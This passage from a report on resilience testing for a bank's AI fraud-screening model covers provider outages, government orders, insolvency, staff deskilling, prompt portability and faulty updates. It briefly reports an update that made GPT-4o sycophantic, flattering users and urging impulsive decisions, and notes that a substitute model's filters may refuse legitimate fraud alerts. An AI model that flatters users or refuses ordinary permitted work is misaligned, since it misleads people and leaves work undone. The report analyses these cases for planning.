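The bank's engineers may also lose the tools they would use to build a workaround. Wu tested for this on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades those programs make. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to about two-thirds of normal. Existing programs kept trading at their usual rate. On a second blockchain, Base, the clearest daily effect was a smaller fall of 12%, two days after the outage. If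 Northmere's plan depends on engineers writing a connection to another model during an outage, they should rehearse it without an AI coding assistant.

### When the provider withdraws the model

Planned retirement is the least disruptive form of permanent loss. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly available model. Northmere would not need its fallback if it could choose, test and approve a replacement in that time, but a bank's approval process can easily take longer. A useful exercise would start with the retirement notice and count the working days until the replacement is live.

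A provider can also cut off a single customer. In June 2025 the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before removing most of its direct access to Claude. News outlets were then reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A bank does not compete with its model provider in this way, but the two could dispute a bill or whether the bank has broken the provider's usage rules.

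If only one bank were affected, it could find outside help more easily than in the case on Northmere's card, but the developer could tell its resellers to refuse the bank too.

### When a government intervenes

In 2026 the US government acted first against a provider and then against particular models. Its dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and in autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. CBS News reports that agencies had to stop immediately and that only the Defense Department got up to six months, but Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* describes a six-month phase-out of existing uses across all agencies.

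Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic at once. He gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, on 5 March, was much narrower. It barred contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their work for the US military, as Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that contractors could keep using Claude for all other work. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) notes that the company had already argued that the law could not apply to its customers'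 other work. By then some contractors were cutting ties with Anthropic anyway, Fortune (2026) reported.

For six days, a bank with US military contracts had to choose between following an official announcement that seemed to forbid all dealings with its provider and relying on a legal argument that most dealings were still allowed. Northmere has no such contracts, but some large banks do. Their test should require someone to decide, before legal review is complete, whether to switch off a working model.

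The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court on the 13th to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, more than eight months after the designation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A bank should therefore not count on a court to restore its provider within a tolerance measured in hours.

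The order against Claude Fable 5 is a better basis for Northmere's test, because every customer lost a commercial product already in use. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time (22:21 in London) on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

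Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and no worse than what other public models allowed. The officials responded with export controls, which treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled product as an export even if the person is in the US, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, about 19 days after the order.

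A loss of that length needs a much stronger fallback than the one on Northmere's card. If 500 alerts arrive each hour and the fallback starts after four hours, investigators or a second model would have to sort at least 452 alerts an hour so that no payment waits more than 48 hours during the 19 days. Northmere's rate of 200 an hour, which is enough for its 72-hour test, would fall short on the fourth day. Whether any bank could sustain 452 an hour depends on its staff and second-model capacity.

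The order affecting Fable did not cover Anthropic's other models, so a bank that had already tested the older Opus 4.8 could have switched to it that night. The same plan would have been little help on 23 November, when all the company's models were failing, and would not have helped a military contractor covered by the Pentagon's designation at all. A scenario card therefore needs to list which of the provider's models are unavailable.

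A test should also cover the model's return. RANE (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came back, it passed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Northmere could have sent alerts to the restored model and received answers from a different one. The bank should run old alerts with known outcomes through a restored model before relying on it again.

British banks should also consider a version of this order that cuts off only foreign customers. In June, American customers lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones. If providers become able to verify nationality, a future order could leave US banks working normally while Northmere waits for a licence. The handling of Mythos 5 suggests this could happen. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was back, but Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that Mythos 5 was still limited to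 a narrow set of American organisations.

The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was different because it delayed a new model and took nothing away from existing customers. At the government's request, OpenAI began in late June with a preview for a small group of partners. Quartz reported that there were about 20 of them and that general release followed on 9 July, once the administration had approved it. Even a two-week delay would matter to a bank whose current model was about to be retired. Northmere could add such a delay to a retirement test by setting a fixed shutdown date for the old model and no release date for its successor.

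### When the provider becomes insolvent

No leading model provider has yet become insolvent, so the evidence has to come from regulation, law and the collapse of other technology suppliers. The PRA's supervisory statement on outsourcing and third-party risk, SS2/21, distinguishes a planned exit, which a firm makes for commercial or strategic reasons, from a stressed exit, which follows the failure or insolvency of the supplier. The PRA has no preferred form of stressed exit. A firm may bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or find some other solution, as long as its important business services continue. It should also consider temporary measures, such as contract terms that let it keep using the service for a transitional period.

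Northmere can negotiate for such a period, early notice of financial trouble, help with the move and the return of its data. But an insolvent provider may not have the money or staff to keep these promises. Under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, a customer licensed to use intellectual property can keep that right if the bankrupt company abandons the contract, but it cannot force the company to keep running a service. A bank that only sends requests to the provider's computers may not hold such a licence.

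An insolvent supplier may keep operating for a time. When the British technology company 2e2 collapsed in January 2013, its administrators asked customers for nearly £1 million to keep the data centres running and warned that retrieving customers' data could take up to 16 weeks. An insolvency test for Northmere could include a similar demand, due within a day or two, to find out who can authorise payment.

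Escrow is the traditional protection against a software supplier's collapse. The supplier deposits a copy of its code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs. For a foundation model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Few developers of closed models would want to risk their most valuable asset for one bank.

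Even with the weights, Northmere would need hardware to run the model. Suppose the model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes. The bank would need at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to load them, and more to process requests and to cover a breakdown. Hardware on this scale might well be enough for 500 alerts an hour, but the bank would have to own or reserve it before the insolvency.

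The bank would also need the developer's software for running the model, the settings and filters around it, engineers who understood them and a legal right to use it all. It would then have to validate the resulting system, because the same weights can give different answers on different hardware or software. An export order might stop the escrow agent from releasing the weights to a British bank. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the bank must still run and validate the model.

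A cloud company that already hosts the model has most of what Northmere would lack. The most valuable promise the bank could get may therefore be its reseller's assurance that the reseller has the right to keep running the model after the developer fails. Northmere should ask to see the clause that grants this right.

### Settings for each kind of loss

The settings below suit a bank with a tolerance of 48 hours. Outages of 10 or 24 hours cannot breach that tolerance by themselves, but they test how quickly the bank notices the loss, decides what to do and clears the backlog. The last column marks the settings that are judgements because the evidence gives no figure.

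| Kind of loss | Warning | Duration to test | What comes back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technical outage | None | 10 hours, with no estimate from the provider | The same model | Chu and colleagues: over 90% of incidents ended within 10 hours |
| Outage at a shared supplier | None | 24 hours, with a rival provider and some of the bank's own systems also down | The same model | Amazon's outage lasted about 15 hours; the rest is a margin |
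| Cyber attack on the provider | None | 72 hours | The same model, possibly altered | Attacks on other kinds of supplier; no clear precedent at a leading model provider in Wu's registry |
| Planned retirement | 60 days | Permanent, with the successor two weeks late | Nothing | Anthropic's notice period; the delay to GPT-5.6 |
| Cut-off of one customer | 5 days | Permanent | Perhaps the same model through a reseller | Windsurf's loss of access to Claude |
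| Government order against one model | 90 minutes, late on a Friday | 19 days; in a harsher version, permanent for non-US customers | A model that may behave differently | The Fable 5 order, as described by Anthropic, Fortune and RANE |
| Government action against a provider | None, and 6 days before its scope is clear | Permanent for the work it covers | Nothing the bank can count on | The Pentagon's designation, as reported by Bloomberg Government and Reuters |
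| Insolvency | Two weeks of rumours, then one day's notice | One more week of service if customers pay, then permanent | The bank's data, after up to 16 weeks | The collapse of 2e2 for the payment demand and the 16 weeks; the other timings are judgements |

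## Can staff or a second model take over?

Whatever the cause of the loss, Northmere still has to sort 12,000 alerts a day. Its investigators know the work but are slow. A second model is fast, but it may sort the alerts differently, and its provider may lack the capacity to take on a new customer during an outage. A test therefore has to measure how many alerts the fallback clears and how many frauds it misses.

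### How long investigators can hold the queue

Northmere just survives the 72-hour outage on its scenario card if investigators start by hour 4 and sort 200 alerts an hour. Suppose the sample shifts show that staff clear only 4,000 alerts a day, or about 167 an hour, averaged over nights and weekends and allowing for the suspicious payments they must still examine.

Assume first that they start the moment the model fails and take the oldest alerts first. An alert that arrives *t* days into the outage has 12,000*t* alerts ahead of it. Staff reach it 12,000*t*/4,000 = 3*t* days after the outage began, so it waits

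*t*(12,000/4,000 − 1) = 2*t* days.

An alert that arrives at the end of day 1 waits exactly 48 hours. Every later alert will exceed the tolerance unless the model comes back or the bank finds more capacity. The first breach comes at the end of day 3, with 24,000 payments waiting. If staff start four hours late, the first breach comes at hour 70, two hours before the model's return time on Northmere's card, so a shortfall of 33 alerts an hour makes the bank fail a test it would otherwise have passed.

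Because staff work through the queue in order, every payment they release from the first breach onwards is already late. If they took the newest alerts first, they could release 4,000 payments a day promptly, but the payments they passed over would start to breach at the end of day 2. Working in order is better under Northmere's tolerance, though its customers might prefer that staff take the newest alerts first.

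Doubling capacity to 8,000 alerts a day from the start would postpone the first breach to the end of day 6. But extra staff rarely arrive at once. If they take two days to find and brief, the breach comes at the end of day 4, and the bank gains one extra day instead of three.

Putting large payments first makes the breach come sooner. If a tenth of the alerts concern large payments, staff spend 1,200 of their 4,000 daily decisions on those. That leaves 2,800 for the other 10,800 alerts, and the wait for a small payment first exceeds 48 hours at hour 65. Managers may still choose this, since a late house purchase can do more harm than a late gift, but they can't claim to have stayed within a tolerance that covers every payment.

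Northmere could do much more with a simple rule that automatically releases small payments to people the customer has paid before. If the rule covers 8,000 alerts a day, staff can keep up with the rest indefinitely.

| Fallback | First payment to wait longer than 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Staff clear 4,000 a day | End of day 3 |
| Staff clear 8,000 a day from the start | End of day 6 |
| Staff clear 4,000 a day, then 8,000 from the end of day 2 | End of day 4 |
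| Staff clear 4,000 a day, large payments first | Hour 65 for small payments, never for large ones |
| A rule releases 4,000 a day and staff clear 4,000 | End of day 4 |
| A rule releases 8,000 a day and staff clear 4,000 | Never |
| A rule releases 4,000 a day, and staff double to 8,000 at the end of day 2 | Never; the longest wait is one day |

Releasing payments by rule lets some fraud through. Suppose 240 of each day's 12,000 alerts are real frauds and the model normally releases 12 of them by mistake. If 3 in every 1,000 payments that the broad rule releases are frauds, it lets through 24 a day, twice the model's total, even before counting staff mistakes. Northmere would then meet the test's time requirement but fail on fraud. At the same rate, the narrower rule lets through 12, so staff would have to catch every fraud in their share to match the model. Fraudsters can also learn what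 the rule allows, so it becomes less safe the longer it runs.

Under Northmere's card, no one may release an alert unchecked, so managers would have to agree beforehand that the rule counts as a check. The bank may already have such a rule. tianpan.co's *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now*, a guide for software engineers, warns teams against deleting the simpler system that a model replaced. Northmere's old sorting rules are two years out of date, but the bank can test them on last month's alerts and count the frauds they would have released.

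### Do the investigators still have the skill?

For two years the investigators have seen mostly alerts the model referred to them, so someone who joined last year may never have sorted an unfiltered queue.

The best-known evidence of deskilling, which means losing a skill by relying on a machine, comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, when the AI was on for some days and off for others, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. This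 is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, and much else changed between the two periods. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks the extra workload could explain the result. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) suspects that the two groups of patients still differed after adjustment, and notes that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

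Another figure from the study suggests the same thing. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. That gap could be chance, but it may mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A newer trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used the AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest decline.

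Pedersen and colleagues suggest the studies disagree because their doctors had stopped using the AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. If so, Northmere's investigators would be at their worst in the first days of an outage, while the 48 hours run down, because they would have been relying on the model until it failed.

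In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The evidence also transfers poorly to a bank, because doctors using the AI still examined every patient themselves, while Northmere's investigators have handed over most of the sorting entirely.

Evidence from office work is closer to the task but weaker. Some of the recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) had become reluctant to review applications by hand, or found it difficult, and junior ones feared they could not do parts of the job without AI. In a puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker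 solvers may have asked more. People's scores while using the AI also overstated what they could do alone, so such scores could mislead planners.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 resembled a real outage. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. During the ban, experienced developers were no less productive overall, though they were slightly slower on simple tasks such as debugging, and less experienced developers produced more and better work. ChatGPT was only a few months old, so few developers had had time to lose their skills by relying on it.

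For Northmere, a loss of accuracy would matter more than a loss of speed. If investigators slowed by 11%, the gap in the puzzle experiment, the first breach would come at hour 68 instead of hour 72. If they had previously caught 95% of frauds and that rate fell by a fifth, about the same relative drop as in the Polish doctors' detection rate, they would miss about 20 of the 80 frauds in a day's 4,000 alerts instead of 4. Neither figure is a forecast, but the second is a reason to measure investigators' accuracy as well as their speed.

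Regular practice is the obvious remedy. Northmere could ask investigators to sort a few hundred alerts a week before they see the model's answers, and track their speed and the frauds they miss. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. People who received feedback meant to make them think about how they were using an AI assistant later scored close to a group that had never had an assistant.

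But practice takes paid time away from other work, and the better the model gets, the less often anyone needs the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm's choice of whether to keep staff engaged and shows that it also depends on how easily those staff can leave for another employer. A bank that has cut its investigation team to pay for the model will find it hardest to make time for practice.

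### What does not carry over to a second model

A second model could clear 12,000 alerts a day without much trouble if its provider allowed enough requests. But Northmere has spent two years adapting its instructions and software to the first model.

Each time the first model misread some kind of payment, someone at Northmere added a sentence to its instructions, known as a prompt, and another model may respond to that sentence differently. In an example from tianpan.co, one model returns a clean, structured answer to a prompt, while another wraps the same answer in formatting marks. Northmere lost an hour in June to a change of that sort.

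Tool connections need work too. If the first model looks up customer records before it decides, the second model must be able to make the same request in a form the bank's systems accept. Safety filters differ between providers, so the second model may refuse to process fraud alerts that quote threats or describe how a scam works, and those alerts then go back to the investigators. Any fine-tuning, which is extra training on the bank's own cases, stays with the first provider.

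Researchers have measured how well prompts tuned on one model work on another, though not on fraud alerts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts between 11 models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt tuned on another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the receiving model's baseline. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) had better results with prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3. They usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and a few made results worse.

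Results varied widely around those averages. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best chess-puzzle prompt from each of seven models and tried it on seven others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One model's prompt raised accuracy on all seven of the others, while the prompt that had produced the largest gain on its own model lowered accuracy on five of seven.

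In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), experimenters cut the worked examples in a prompt to the minimum that one model needed, then gave the shortened prompt to other models. One such prompt failed on all five other models. But another model handled most of the shortened prompts it received, scoring 95.4% on average.

So a prompt written for the first model will probably work tolerably well on the second, but occasionally it will fail badly. Northmere can't predict which will happen from how well the prompt works on the first model. It should write a separate prompt for the second model and test it on old alerts with known outcomes, then repeat the test whenever it changes either prompt or either provider changes its model.

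In that test, Northmere needs to count the frauds released and, separately, the honest payments sent to investigators. Overall accuracy is the wrong score because, with 240 frauds among 12,000 alerts, a model that released every payment would be 98% accurate. If the first model refers 1,000 payments a day to investigators and the second refers 5,000, the backlog moves to the investigators, who can clear only 4,000 a day.

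The second model also needs the bank's formal approval. The Bank of England and the FCA run the AI Consortium, a forum of financial firms, technology companies and other experts. In June, its members noted that banks often class generative AI systems as high risk under SS1/23, the PRA's principles for managing models (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Approving such a system takes longer than a weekend, so if Northmere has not approved the second model before the outage, it should assume in the test that the model is unavailable.

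### When everyone switches to the same substitute

Northmere's test may show that the second model works perfectly when demand is normal. But when the first provider fails, thousands of other customers will also try to use the second, which could overload it.

Suppose three providers handle 60, 25 and 15 of every 100 requests, and each can handle a fifth more than its normal load. If the largest fails, the other two can absorb only 8 of its 60 requests. If the smallest fails, the other two can absorb all 15 of its requests, with room for 2 more. A bank that normally uses a small provider and falls back on a large one is therefore much safer than a bank that does the reverse, even though both can truthfully report that they have two providers.

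People do switch to other AI services during outages. During one ChatGPT outage, searches for Claude nearly doubled and traffic to the Chinese service DeepSeek rose by 109%, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. It is harder to establish whether such a surge has ever brought down a substitute.

The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had brought down ChatGPT in the outages of 3 September 2026, although OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after Anthropic's. Anthropic later blamed an infrastructure issue and OpenAI a routing error, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

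In an earlier outage, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all went down on the same day. Perplexity showed visitors an over-capacity message, which Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* attributes to a surge in requests. Those requests probably came from users shut out of the other two services, though the article doesn't identify their source.

The clearest case of a surge on a substitute followed a boycott campaign that urged people to leave ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Claude then failed under what Anthropic called unprecedented demand. Those users moved over several days, whereas in an outage they would all move within the hour, and companies' software would switch automatically at the same time.

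Overload can also occur inside a single provider. OpenAI describes an incident in which a configuration change sent far more web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. Requests failed or timed out for about 40 minutes until engineers reversed the change. A provider overloaded by a rival's customers would have no such change to reverse.

Public evidence therefore supports each step in the argument (customers move, demand can overwhelm a provider, overloaded servers fail), but it includes no proven case of one provider's outage bringing down another. Because each step is supported, the scenario meets the chain-of-causes standard for plausibility. Northmere can't estimate from this evidence how slow the second model would be, so it should test several levels of service, such as full speed, half speed and a provider that accepts no new customers.

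The AI Consortium's group on concentration risk similarly reported in June that firms have limited alternatives for both models and computing power. The group relied partly on a survey of its members' professional contacts, so this is informed opinion more than measurement. According to the Bank of England's minutes, Consortium members had discussed in February how the concentrated supply of computing capacity and specialist skills could limit firms' response when a widely used AI service fails. A bank with a contract for a second model might still lack the servers to run it or the engineers to connect it.

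Northmere can avoid the rush by paying to reserve capacity at the second provider. It should check whether the contract guarantees a number of requests per hour during a general shortage or only promises best efforts. tianpan.co also recommends sending the backup a trickle of normal traffic to keep the connection working and measure quality. A 1% trickle would be 120 alerts a day, including two or three frauds, so Northmere would need about six weeks to see 100 frauds. The trickle will reveal a broken connection quickly, but the bank still needs old alerts to measure the backup's accuracy.

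Northmere could instead run a small open-weight model on its own machines. The model would probably sort alerts less well, but no other bank could use up its capacity.

### Dependencies that a plan leaves out

A written fallback plan can be wrong because the people who wrote it did not know what their suppliers relied on. Suppose Northmere plans to double its capacity by hiring 60 investigators from an outsourcing firm. During the test, someone asks the firm to supply its staff with the model switched off, and learns that they use the same model to summarise each case. Without it, they work at half the speed the firm quoted. Few UK firms understand even their own third-party AI in depth, let alone what their suppliers use. The AI Consortium is working with CMORG's AI Taskforce to make these supply chains easier to see.

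The second model's provider can have hidden dependencies on other companies. On 3 September, SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", Xinhua reports. SpaceXAI evidently runs computers for other companies too, so a backup model that a bank buys from one AI company could be running in another's data centre. Nobody has confirmed that shared computing linked the three companies' outages that day.

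Suppliers' safeguards can also delay recovery. OpenAI (2026) traced its disruption of 23 July 2026 to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service first recovered after about three and a half hours. Then the infrastructure provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic caused a second wave of failures, and full recovery took another three hours. If Northmere had sent its investigators home at the first recovery, it would have had to call them back. A facilitator can test this by announcing that the model is back, then withdrawing it an hour later.

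Requests from within the bank will also compete for the second model, because Northmere uses the lost model to summarise phone calls and draft emails as well as to sort alerts. Suppose the calls and emails generate 2,000 requests an hour, the alerts generate 500, and the second provider accepts 800 in total. If the bank's software switches everything over and treats all requests alike, only 160 alerts an hour get through, fewer than the investigators can sort by hand. According to tianpan.co, engineers who rehearse a failover will probably find early on that the automatic switch works but nobody has built a way to turn off the less important uses. If Northmere can turn them off, all 500 alerts get through each hour, with room for 300 more from the backlog.

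Recovery tools may also depend on the lost provider. Besides the engineers' coding assistant, the bank may lose the chatbot that staff use to find the emergency instructions. Northmere could also lose its means of checking the second model. Many companies use one model to grade another's answers, and if the bank's grader is the model that has failed, nobody can run the quality test that managers want before they approve the switch. Northmere should keep a printed copy of the instructions and a set of old alerts that a plain spreadsheet can score.

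## How can a test model a faulty model update?

After a faulty update, the model keeps producing answers, so Northmere could have an excellent fallback and never use it. A test of this failure has to measure how long the bank takes to notice the fault, and record what its managers then do about a model that still seems to be working.

### What can change while the model's name stays the same

The usual protection against unwanted updates is pinning, which means asking the provider for one dated version of a model instead of the newest one. But the provider runs many other systems between the bank's request and the answer, and it can change most of them without changing the version's name.

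| What the provider can change | How Northmere's alerts might suffer | Does pinning prevent the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training makes the model readier to release payments | Yes, until the provider retires the version |
| System instructions, the text that the model reads before each request | An order to keep answers short cuts into the model's reasoning | Only if the bank writes all the instructions itself |
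| Safety filters, which block some requests and answers | Alerts that quote a scammer's threats come back refused | Not usually |
| Routing, the choice of servers for each request | Some alerts go to servers set up for another purpose | No |
| Numerical precision, the number of digits the computers keep | Close calls between "release" and "refer" go the other way | No |
| Serving software, the programs that run the model and choose its words | A bug removes the likeliest word from consideration | No |

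Small differences in numerical precision could change a model's decision in close cases. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives "refer" a probability of 0.5007 and "release" 0.4993. Anthropic's models computed these probabilities in a 16-bit number format in 2025, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which summarises the company's own account. Both numbers round to 0.5 in that format, so a change in how the software handles ties could reverse the decision. Clear-cut alerts would come out the same, but fraud screening produces many close calls.

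Pinning also lasts only until the provider retires the version. Northmere then has to move to a successor, perhaps before it has approved one, and receives all the intervening changes at once.

In October 2025, the AI Consortium's group on concentration risk listed disruption from model updates among five main risks, according to Bank of England minutes. The Bank also records that members discussed in February how little control firms have over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice.

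### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

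OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) does not give the share of traffic affected by the faulty update, but the company had completed the release before it noticed the fault. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal of which answers to reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

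The automated evaluations before release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, unsurprisingly, since most people enjoy agreement. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

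Northmere could make the same mistake if it judged the model by its investigators' ratings. Investigators with a queue to clear may well prefer a version that refers fewer payments to them, even if it does so by releasing fraudulent ones. Release notes would not have helped much either. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it admits that it included too little detail about them in the notes.

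### Three bugs at once

The faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 were in the infrastructure around the models, so pinning a model version did not protect customers. The dates and shares below come from learn-anthropic.pages.dev.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Models affected | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September; complete by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% at the peak |
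| Misconfigured servers corrupted answers | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | No figure |
| A compiler bug dropped likely words | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No figure |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers misrouted far more requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the worst hour was on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted while using the programming tool.

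A bank's exposure depended on where it bought the model, and customers of the cloud resellers were largely unaffected. At the peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon and less than 0.0004% through Google. The other two faults did not affect the resellers.

The corrupted answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text, which Northmere's software could catch with a simple format check. The bug in the compiler, which turns engineers' code into instructions for the chips, was much harder to find. Different steps of the calculation used different precision and gave different results for which word was most likely, and the most likely word sometimes vanished from the list. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the underlying bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the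 cause. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools changed the result.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, in a passage the programmer Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. The three faults together produced a confusing mix of symptoms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

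According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped engineers isolate the bugs. Anthropic described two of the bugs as resolved on 9 September, but added three days later that one had also affected Opus 3. A bank that had restarted its model after the first announcement might have had to stop it again.

The repair also changed the models' behaviour slightly. Anthropic replaced a fast approximate method of choosing words with an exact one and warned that some users might need to adjust their settings.

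### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

The best-documented case of 2026 also comes from Anthropic, which published the dates and causes of three changes that made Claude Code worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the changes did not affect the model's weights or the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers, because long pauses made the tool appear frozen. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, to save computing, it changed the tool to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.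 On 16 April it instructed the model to write more briefly, and it withdrew that instruction four days later after one evaluation in a wider set showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives no share of traffic for any of these changes. It lists the checks that the reasoning bug passed, including human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the engineers looking for it, who needed more than a week to find the cause. The company had begun investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual ones. Fortune (2026) reported that by late April a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

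Northmere's alert sorting would have carried on as normal, but its engineers might have been writing the bank's software with a worse assistant. The bank should also set the reasoning effort in every request, so that a new default cannot change it.

The security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update on 19 July 2024. The fault was obvious because it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines still needed manual repair.

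### How soon would Northmere notice?

OpenAI and Anthropic had millions of users to complain to them, but Northmere's model has none, so the bank has to check the outputs itself. Complaints from bank customers will reveal a model that is too strict much sooner than one that is too lenient, because a customer whose honest payment is stuck will ring the same day, while a fraud victim may take weeks to realise what has happened.

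Suppose it counts a decision as wrong if an experienced investigator, given the same alert, would have decided differently. Normally 2% of the model's 12,000 daily decisions are wrong, which is 240. A faulty update raises the rate to 5%, or 600, and so adds 360 wrong decisions a day. Reviewers check 200 randomly chosen outputs daily and raise an alarm if they find at least 10 errors. If each output has a chance *p* of being wrong, the daily chance of an alarm is

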